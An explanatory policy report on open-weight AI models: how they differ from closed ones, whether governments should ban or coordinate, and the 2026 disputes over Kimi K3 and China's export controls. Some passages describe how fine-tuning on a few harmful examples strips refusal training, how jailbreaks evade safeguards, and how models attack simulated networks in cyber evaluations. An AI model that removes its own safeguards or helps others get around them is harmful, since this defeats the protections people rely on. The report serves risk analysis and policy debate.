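# Government coordination or prohibition: how to respond to harms from open-source AI models

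## What are open-weight models, and what do prohibition and coordination mean?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer publishes its files for anyone to download. A hospital, a start-up or a criminal can then run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass on copies. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer or an approved host controls, and customers can only send it requests and receive answers.

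Businesses and researchers like open-weight models because they are cheap to adapt and nobody can take them away. That permanence also worries governments. If a model can help someone attack a power grid or make a virus, publishing it makes that help permanently available. Some people want a legal ban on publishing or using the most capable open-weight models. Others want governments to work together to test models, share warnings, strengthen defences and prosecute misuse. Both "ban" and "coordination" can refer to various measures, and people disagree partly because they have different ones in mind.

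### Weights, fine-tuning and hosting

A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running the model on a huge number of examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the outputs. Training is the expensive part, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

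Changing a finished model typically takes much less knowledge and computing power than training one from scratch, and the gap will probably widen, according to *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Users can fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of new examples. This adjusts the weights to suit a new task or language. They can also store the weights less precisely (quantisation) or delete some of them (pruning).

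Safeguards are the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests or lack harmful knowledge. Refusal training adjusts the model's weights, so more training can undo it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. The paper is by researchers at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself releases open-weight models.

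Where a model runs matters for any policy. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, distinguish three places a model can run: the user's own hardware, a general cloud service such as Microsoft Azure, and a dedicated platform such as Together or Amazon Bedrock, which runs the model and sells access to it. Only the dedicated platform knows by default which model its customers are using. Many image generators can run on a phone or laptop, while the largest language models need substantial computing power and expertise.

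"Hosting" can also mean storing the files for download, as Hugging Face and GitHub do. Both kinds of host are potential chokepoints, meaning firms that many users depend on and that a government can regulate.

### Open-weight and open-source

People often call open-weight models "open source", but most of them do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An outsider who has only the weights can run and alter a model but cannot rebuild it or check how it was trained. Llama does not meet the definition because Meta attaches restrictive licence terms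 and does not release the training code. A law against "open-source AI" that used this definition would not cover Llama or most of the other models that people argue about.

Openness also comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels, from models that outsiders cannot access, through chat applications and paid API access, to full release of weights, data and code. Even with full release, a model is harder to understand than ordinary software. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) points out that an expert can read a program's code and work out what it will do, but nobody can yet do this as fully with a model.

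### Why publication is irreversible

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Hugging Face can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but people who have already downloaded the model can still share it directly with one another. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party could control it. Restricting who may download a model does not help much either. Meta limited access to the first LLaMA when it released the model in 2023, but the weights leaked online.

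The provider of a closed model can monitor requests for signs of abuse, block an account, or fix a fault for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model normally can't see how people use it, and fixes reach only those who choose to install them. This privacy appeals to hospitals, because confidential patient records never leave the building, but it also protects criminals.

People can also misuse a model without knowing how to remove its safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that one professional team can remove them and publish the modified model, which ordinary users can then download and run as is.

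Safeguards on closed models can fail too. Users find wordings that get around them ("jailbreaks"), and some developers let customers fine-tune closed models in ways that weaken the safeguards. Bateman and colleagues thought it was hard to tell how often the theoretical safety advantages of closed models hold up in practice. A fair assessment compares open-weight models with closed models as they actually run.

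### Four kinds of harm

Sexual abuse imagery covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and sexual images of real people made without their consent. Making it doesn't require an advanced model. As Kapoor and colleagues describe, people fine-tune small image generators to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the tuned model, a novice can use it. A rule aimed only at the most capable models would not address this harm.

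Attackers may use a model to find flaws in software, write the code to exploit them, or both. Defenders need much the same ability to check their own systems, so it is hard to tell a dangerous model from a useful one.

The fear about biological weapons is that a model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in July 2026 that biology may strongly favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence against it takes years to roll out even in the best case.

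The remaining harm is that agents, AI systems that carry out actions such as running programs or using websites, might act outside human control. Openness could plausibly increase this risk, since nobody can shut down downloaded agents centrally, but the argument is so far only theoretical. Tse and colleagues deliberately left loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

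### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of publishing a model is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it, given the models and other tools that already exist. This is different from all the harm someone can do with the model. If a model only repeats what a search engine would find, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if the text looks alarming.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed assessing marginal risk in six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainty. In early 2024 they applied these steps to two cases, and judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people. The judgement on software has not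 held up well, since by February 2026 Bengio and colleagues were describing AI agents that find previously unknown flaws.

Much depends on the baseline. NTIA set a demanding one and counted a risk as marginal only if it met all of these conditions:

- open models pose more of it than comparable closed models do
- it exceeds the risk from other technologies and from lesser AI models
- it comes from future open models, over and above those already public

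That last condition follows from the fact that release is irreversible, so restricting publication works best before the weights are out. It also creates a timing problem, which NTIA acknowledged, because most evidence about risk comes from models that are already public.

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. When the lag is short, an open release adds little new capability, though it may still make existing capability available without monitoring or working safeguards.

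Small increases in harm also accumulate. Suppose that each of ten successive releases raises expected harm by 5 per cent over the previous level. Each release looks tolerable compared with its predecessor, but after the tenth, expected harm is about 63 per cent higher than at the start. Bengio and colleagues warn of this pattern, which a government will miss if it compares each new model only with the last one.

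### Forms of prohibition

A ban on publishing forbids the developer from releasing the weights. It is the only one of the bans considered here that can take effect before a public copy exists. A ban on hosting applies to the sites that store the files, the companies that run the model for customers, or both. A ban on importing covers weights from abroad, which are usually downloaded and so don't go through customs. A ban on business use forbids companies from building products on a model, and a ban on possession makes it illegal to keep a copy.

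Each of these can carry civil penalties, such as a fine or a court order, or criminal ones, which may include prison. Lawmakers also have to choose which models to cover, which they might do by level of capability, the developer's country, or the model's purpose. This choice can determine whether a ban is workable. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally infeasible to stop the spread of ordinary image generators, but both feasible and warranted to crack down on versions tailored for making sexual images of people without their consent.

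People often confuse bans on business use with other kinds of prohibition. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reported that the US Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, which would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. Amodei objected that this would do nothing about cyber or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He has an interest here, since Anthropic sells closed models and people had accused it of wanting such a ban to protect its sales. But his objection holds, because a business-use ban mainly binds people who obey the law, though it might serve some other purpose, such as reducing dependence on China.

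### Forms of coordination

Coordination begins with testing. Government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test models for dangerous capabilities. For an open-weight model, testers have to assess what a determined attacker could make it do after fine-tuning, because testing only the unmodified version can badly understate the danger.

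After a model is released, agencies and companies cannot monitor private use, but they can track altered versions on public sites, look for patterns of abuse on comparable closed models, and share incident reports.

Defence means making targets harder to hurt. Bengio and colleagues give examples such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling vaccines, and keeping offline backups so that a hacked organisation can recover. They add that there is little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI-enabled harm.

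Governments can prosecute people who misuse a tool without restricting the tool itself. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that nearly all US states already prohibit sexual deepfakes made without consent. International agreements can extend any of these measures across borders through shared tests, joint investigations or common limits on release.

Curl and Rozenshtein also separate policies that weaken attackers from policies that strengthen defenders. Export controls and licences are meant to keep a capability from attackers, while investment in cybersecurity is meant to protect people on the assumption that attackers will get it anyway. They prefer strengthening defenders where possible, because restrictions encourage workarounds, concentrate power in whoever enforces them, and can impair useful abilities along with dangerous ones. They make an exception for threats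 with no workable defence, such as nuclear weapons. If Amodei is right about biology, engineered pandemics may belong in that exception too, which would make the case for restriction much stronger for biology than for software.

### Three goals

A policy on open-weight models can aim to reduce the number of dangerous capabilities that exist, the number of people with access to them, or the harm those people cause. Arguments go wrong when one side criticizes a policy for failing to do something it was not meant to do.

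Attackers could use a model that is very good at finding software flaws to break into systems, while defenders could use it to repair them. Bengio and colleagues cite a report that Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that finds such flaws, directly foiled attempts to exploit one in 2025.

| Policy | Goal | Effect on the flaw-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training or on chip sales | Fewer capabilities | The model may arrive later, or never |
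| Ban on publishing | Fewer people with access | The developer keeps the model; outsiders do not get the weights |
| Ban on hosting | Fewer people with access | Casual users lose the easy download; existing copies remain |
| Ban on business use | Fewer people with access | Law-abiding firms lose a way to check their own code; criminals lose nothing |
| Early access for defenders | Less harm | Software makers can repair flaws before attackers have the tool |
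| Prosecution of break-ins | Less harm | Some people who have the model are deterred or caught |

Testing has no row because a test result has no effect until somebody acts on it. A ban on publishing may also slow the spread of capabilities a little, by denying other developers a model to build on. They could still use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, because it requires access only to those outputs.

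### Combining them

Prohibition and coordination can be combined. A treaty, which is a form of coordination, may require every signatory to ban publishing models above some capability level. Testing can also be combined with a ban. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews have no force unless governments also ban the models that fail. Amodei rejects a ban on open-weight models as a category but wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. If developers must keep the weights of a failing model private, the testing requirement is a conditional ban on publishing.

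There are also milder mixtures of prohibition and coordination. According to Tse and colleagues, who are describing their own side's release, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A government could require all developers to follow that sequence. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting open weights in 2024 and proposed that the government gather evidence, build the capacity to respond quickly, and keep the option of restricting certain classes of model later.

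## Which restrictions on open models have governments proposed or adopted?

Neither the United States nor China has imposed a general ban on publishing open-weight models. Two measures from October 2026 are far narrower. The US government barred its civilian agencies from using DeepSeek, and China began requiring companies to register certain transfers of AI technology abroad. Most other proposals are bills that never became law or ideas that officials discussed and then dropped. Many would restrict models based on who made them or how, rather than on what the models can do.

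### Early American bills

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have banned developers from releasing certain models, open or closed, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a modified version of it, would cause or materially enable "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train.

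Under the bill, California's attorney general could have sought civil penalties for a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down all copies of a model under their control. The rule did not cover other copies, so publishing weights would not in itself have broken it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a threshold based on size and cost would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

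Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would have banned the import of any AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, along with AI exports to China and joint research with Chinese institutions. Wilful violations of the import ban would have carried the penalties in US export-control law, which are up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The bill set no capability threshold. Read literally, it would have made it a crime for an American to download even a small, harmless Chinese model, while leaving American models with dangerous abilities legal. The bill went to a Senate committee, and Congress has not passed it.

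### Measures that officials considered in 2025

During 2025, the Trump administration discussed several less drastic ways of limiting Chinese models, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). All were aimed at what American companies do.

| Proposal | Effect on American companies | Consequence for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Putting several Chinese AI labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List | They would in effect lose access to the labs' models unless they had a licence | Export-control penalties |
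| A security advisory from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office | They would face official discouragement from using Chinese models | None in law |
| An executive order on hosting | They could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security | Liability for any breach |
| Commerce Department rules on supply chains | The draft rules targeted Chinese open models | The drafts circulated only inside the administration |

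The order on hosting might have worked as a ban in practice. Few hosts could honestly have guaranteed that a model had no hidden flaws, so a cautious company would probably have stopped offering Chinese models.

The Entity List mainly controls exports. American companies need a licence to send goods or technology to a company on it. How far a listing could restrict people who only download public files is a legal question.

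Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four proposals, Axios reported. By July 2026, some of those officials had left, more powerful Chinese models had arrived, and support for a ban was growing again.

### Kimi K3 and the distillation allegation

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released a preview of its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the full weights on 27 July. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that K3 scored 57, three points behind the best closed American model, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen tests. K3 was also much cheaper to use.

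On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Fable, one of Anthropic's closed models. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform for querying American models on a large scale, which could switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand.

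Kratsios said the government had information to support this, but did not set out the evidence in his statement. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) gave Fable's release date as 1 July and reported doubts that Moonshot could have distilled it on a large scale in the 15 days before K3 appeared.

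There is better evidence that Moonshot used some of Anthropic's output. The Russian-language outlet The Insider, in *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, described a statistical analysis in which Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers. In February, before Fable was on sale, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of using fake accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. It put the total for Moonshot and two other Chinese labs, DeepSeek and MiniMax, at over 16 million.

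The public evidence does not prove Kratsios's allegation of large-scale distillation from Fable. The figures for fake accounts come from Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot. A model can also learn to call itself Claude from the many Claude answers that people have posted online. Distillation from earlier Claude models still seems plausible.

Moonshot had not responded when NDTV reported the accusation, and ASCII.jp found no official comment from Moonshot, Anthropic or the Chinese embassy. The Insider reported that the Chinese government had called similar American claims groundless earlier.

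Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose covert, large-scale distillation amounted to theft. But Kratsios defended ordinary distillation, which developers use to make smaller and cheaper models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described these statements as a way to act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights.

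The White House was also considering bans and, citing national security, preferred targeting specific Chinese models to a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

The argument over K3 began before Moonshot was due to release the model's full weights, and a ban on publishing works best before release. But Moonshot is in Beijing, and no measure American officials proposed would have legally prevented it from publishing. Sanctions might have given the company more to lose by publishing. The other measures would have limited only what Americans could do with the model afterwards.

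### Safety, Chinese origin and intellectual property

Officials and companies brought several complaints against K3 and other Chinese models, and each complaint calls for a different law.

Safety concerns are about what people can do with a model, whoever made it, so they would justify the same rule for an American open model with the same abilities. As of July, the evidence on K3 was not alarming, at least for cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated it and found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, Axios reported.

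Concerns about Chinese models cover security, data and dependence. In Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, claims that these models carry state censorship and hidden vulnerabilities, and that their developers could be forced to give customers' data to the Chinese government. The warning about data makes sense for a service that a Chinese company runs, but it is much weaker for weights that an American company runs on its own computers. Any hidden vulnerability would still be present in the downloaded weights.

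Dependence on Chinese models is a slower problem. Rogin and Frankel argue that if the world builds on these models, Beijing could gain influence over technical standards, safety rules and the political assumptions built into software. Sen. Tom Cotton's office published a letter making a similar point about American models, that the United States benefits when customers abroad adopt and build on them. This argument is about trade and power, so it would apply even if every Chinese model were perfectly safe.

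Some officials also object to what particular developers do. In 2025, a senior State Department official accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations and of trying to get restricted chips through shell companies (Malay Mail, 2026). Such conduct would be grounds for sanctions against DeepSeek whether or not it published its weights.

The intellectual property complaint concerns how a developer trained its model. Whether a model was distilled from another does not determine whether it is dangerous. Sanctions for distillation could discourage further distillation and protect the income of the company whose model was copied, but they would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

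Bessent argued that Chinese models should have to meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models at the time. Until it had them, an equal standard could not justify treating K3 differently from an American open model.

### The industry letters of 22 and 24 July

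American companies organised quickly against a ban. On 22 July the newly formed Little Tech Association sent letters on behalf of nearly 200 start-ups to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios. The signatories included the investment firm Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. The Next Web reported that they asked the administration for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* describes their warning that losing access to Chinese models could cripple the next generation of American start-ups.

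"Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter of 24 July, defended open weights in general and did not mention China. Its signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that outside researchers can find faults in open models, and that closed models can also be breached or misused. They wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying through distillation, but no sweeping limits on the technique. Kratsios had taken a similar position on distillation two days earlier.

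Press reports differ about who signed because the list grew. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Y Combinator. OpenAI, Google and Amazon are not among them but are on the longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. Anthropic is on neither list.

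Most of the well-known signatories have money at stake. The Decoder notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models. Many supporters would like to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic, and start-ups that build on cheap models want to keep them. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of commercial interest than of low risk, though these interests don't make the arguments wrong.

OpenAI's position is less clear. On 22 July Axios described it as allied with Anthropic in warning officials about powerful open-weight models, but in the same article an OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". OpenAI then signed the letter of 24 July. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models.

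### Anthropic's position

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout from the campaign. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, had already accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted a ban. He supports mandatory safety testing, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities. He also wants Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

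These measures follow from his greatest fear, that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, and he thinks the worst model might be one that the Chinese military keeps secret. His second concern is misuse by criminals or terrorists, which testing is meant to address.

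Amodei agreed with much of the 24 July letter, including its points about competition and customers' control over their own systems. He rejected its assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted tests to determine whether it does. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, and so include China, and thought limited cooperation on biological weapons might be possible.

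His statement and the reports of private lobbying could both be accurate. A company can oppose a ban on all open-weight models and still press for sanctions on developers it accuses of copying its models. Such sanctions might remove several of the strongest open models from the American market, which would benefit Anthropic. Axios also cited an unnamed source who said that every few months, leading labs or their allies had brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not name the labs, and the claim is hard to check.

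### China's Announcement 48

The Chinese government has proposed controls on its own developers' models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, which carries a Bloomberg report, counts 23 AI technologies among them, including language models, agents and chip designs. Exporters of the most advanced language models would need a licence to transfer weights, source code or training methods abroad. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) reads the draft as covering any model that meets at least one of these tests:

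- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least two trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up its weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities

The Straits Times instead reports that the draft covers models that rank in the top ten, as well as models that have at least two trillion parameters and were trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could endanger national security or public safety if it leaked. It does not mention 10²⁶ operations. A very large model trained only on ordinary data and ranked outside the top ten would therefore need a licence under ChinaTalk's reading but not under that of The Straits Times. ChinaTalk is probably right, since its analysis is more detailed, quotes the Chinese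 text and treats the control on training data as a separate item.

The computing threshold matches the one in California's vetoed bill, and in October it covered no models. The largest training runs for released Chinese models used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. ChinaTalk explains that Chinese labs, which are short of chips, often build models that use only a small part of their network for any one task. These models can have a huge number of parameters without needing as much computation to train. Four Chinese models, none of them from DeepSeek, had passed two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion.

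A developer could avoid the parameter test by keeping a model just below two trillion parameters. The ranking test is harder to avoid but very vague, because the draft names no ranking body and rankings often disagree. For example, a modest model could be covered because it ranked ninth on one narrow measure.

The draft restricts open-weight models much less than these tests suggest. It does not cover technology that is already public, and the ministry promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports that involve open-source AI. Foreign customers could use restricted models through apps and websites without a licence. Installing a covered model on computers abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company that owned the computers might also get an automatic licence.

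ChinaTalk observes that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. That would be an odd result for a measure the ministry presents as protection against misuse. Still, an automatic licence would give the government more control than it has when a developer uploads its weights without one, because officials could later stop granting it automatically.

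A registration system took effect on the day of the announcement and will last until the revised catalogue comes into force. Companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to foreigners or transfer control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. Deals already under way must also be registered. The registration form covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to open-sourcing. Registration does not itself forbid anything, but exporters who break the catalogue's rules can be fined and, in serious cases, criminally prosecuted under China's existing trade law.

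The public consultation closed on 15 November. The thresholds and exemptions described here are those of the October draft.

A ministry spokesperson gave safety as the reason, citing the risk that non-state actors would use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. ChinaTalk argues that the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, and notes that Xi Jinping has described intellectual property as part of national security. The draft fits that view better, because a ministry worried mainly about misuse would have little reason to make open publication, which anyone can exploit, easier than a private sale to one foreign company.

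### The White House and Congress after July

The White House spoke in favour of open weights well before K3. Its 2025 AI Action Plan predicted that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and therefore had "geostrategic value". In August 2026 the administration agreed a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration does not plan to publish the text, which states that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release. The framework does not settle how to treat Chinese models, since it relies on companies that want good relations with the US government.

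The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, introduced by Representative Gabe Evans, would promote American open models and contains no prohibitions. A notice from the House Energy and Commerce Democrats, *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026), lists it as H.R. 10152. The subcommittee passed it on 1 September and sent it to the full committee.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to identify what prevents people from adopting American open models and to help remove those barriers. The department would also have to assess the risks of models from "foreign adversaries" and publish comparisons with American ones, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The risks include leaks of personal data, censorship and help with chemical, biological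 or nuclear weapons.

The Chinese state outlet Global Times called this a double standard in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. The outlet is obviously biased, but its criticism is fair when it comes to weapons. An American open model that could help someone make a virus would be just as dangerous as a Chinese one, and people anywhere could download it. Treating models differently by country makes more sense when the concern is censorship or dependence on China. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November.

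The ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian systems became public in October. The Department of Homeland Security ordered it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The ban applies to federal agencies and does not stop private companies or individuals from running DeepSeek's models.

The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China proposed to go further on 20 November, when they published a report with 12 recommendations after a seven-month investigation. They want to prohibit all Chinese-developed AI models in federal systems and in work on federal contracts, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop anyone from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. The recommendations have no legal force. Even if Congress adopted them, most private companies could still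 use Chinese models outside government work.

The committees examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, use these models. All three companies said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Tom Uren, a writer on cybersecurity, found the report vague about the specific dangers. The report warns that ordinary security tests might miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren replies in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) that the same is presumably true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it already treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that model files have not been altered.

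Uren thought the best recommendation was to build an American alternative to Chinese models. The committees proposed a national open-weight initiative that would give developers public computing power, shared testing facilities, and lawful access to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This would address dependence on China better than a ban alone, since companies would have something else to use. It would make open models safer only if the shared testing led developers to hold back dangerous ones.

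In early December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Political pressure may reduce the use of Chinese models even without a law. One source told Axios in July that the real change was "slower and more durable" than a ban, and came through government purchasing rules, threats of Entity List action and public campaigns against companies that use the models. Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but by November it was telling the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor may also have had a commercial reason, since SpaceX, which bought it in August, develops the competing Grok models.

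## How much danger do open-weight models add?

The best evidence that open-weight models add danger concerns cyberattacks. By August 2026, anyone with enough computing power could download a model that sometimes broke through a small simulated company network without human help, and the model's safeguards did not prevent this. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner and harder to interpret. There is very little evidence that publishing weights increases the risk of losing control of AI.

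All of these judgements depend on what closed models can already do, and so on how far open-weight models lag behind them.

### The open-weight lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model then available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date.

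"Not significantly better" is a standard generous to open models. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher best-estimate score, the average lag would have been six months.

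The average gap in score between open and closed models was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, which suggests that Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag is low. Epoch itself says the estimate may be too short because open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and because closed labs do not always release their best models.

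*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap on private tests was almost twice the gap on public ones. It also warned that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and those companies may serve a degraded version.

A US government evaluation shows the problem with public tests. Z.ai said its GLM-5.2 model was roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and never published.

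*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by UK AISI in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyberattack tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a person with no security background could do to some that usually need ten years' experience. It then matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar success rate and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

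The upper end of the 4 to 7 month range comes from a longer test called "The Last Ones", in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyberattack even when it came out. The range therefore describes GLM-5.2 well but understates how far DeepSeek's model trails the leading models on long attacks.

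Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the larger gap on the network test fitted a wider pattern, in which open models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). AISI was more cautious, because it had only a few simulated networks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

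The institute also said nobody should draw conclusions about other capabilities from its figure, since it had tested only cyber ones. The lag can differ by subject even for a single model. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, but its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. A developer can train a model heavily on programming, which helps with hacking, without making it equally good at virology, so any figure for biology taken from these tests would be a guess.

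AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used external data to estimate the general gap at four to eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind on cyber tests.

| Source of estimate | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, for January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter standard |
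| AISI, from external data | General | 4 to 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
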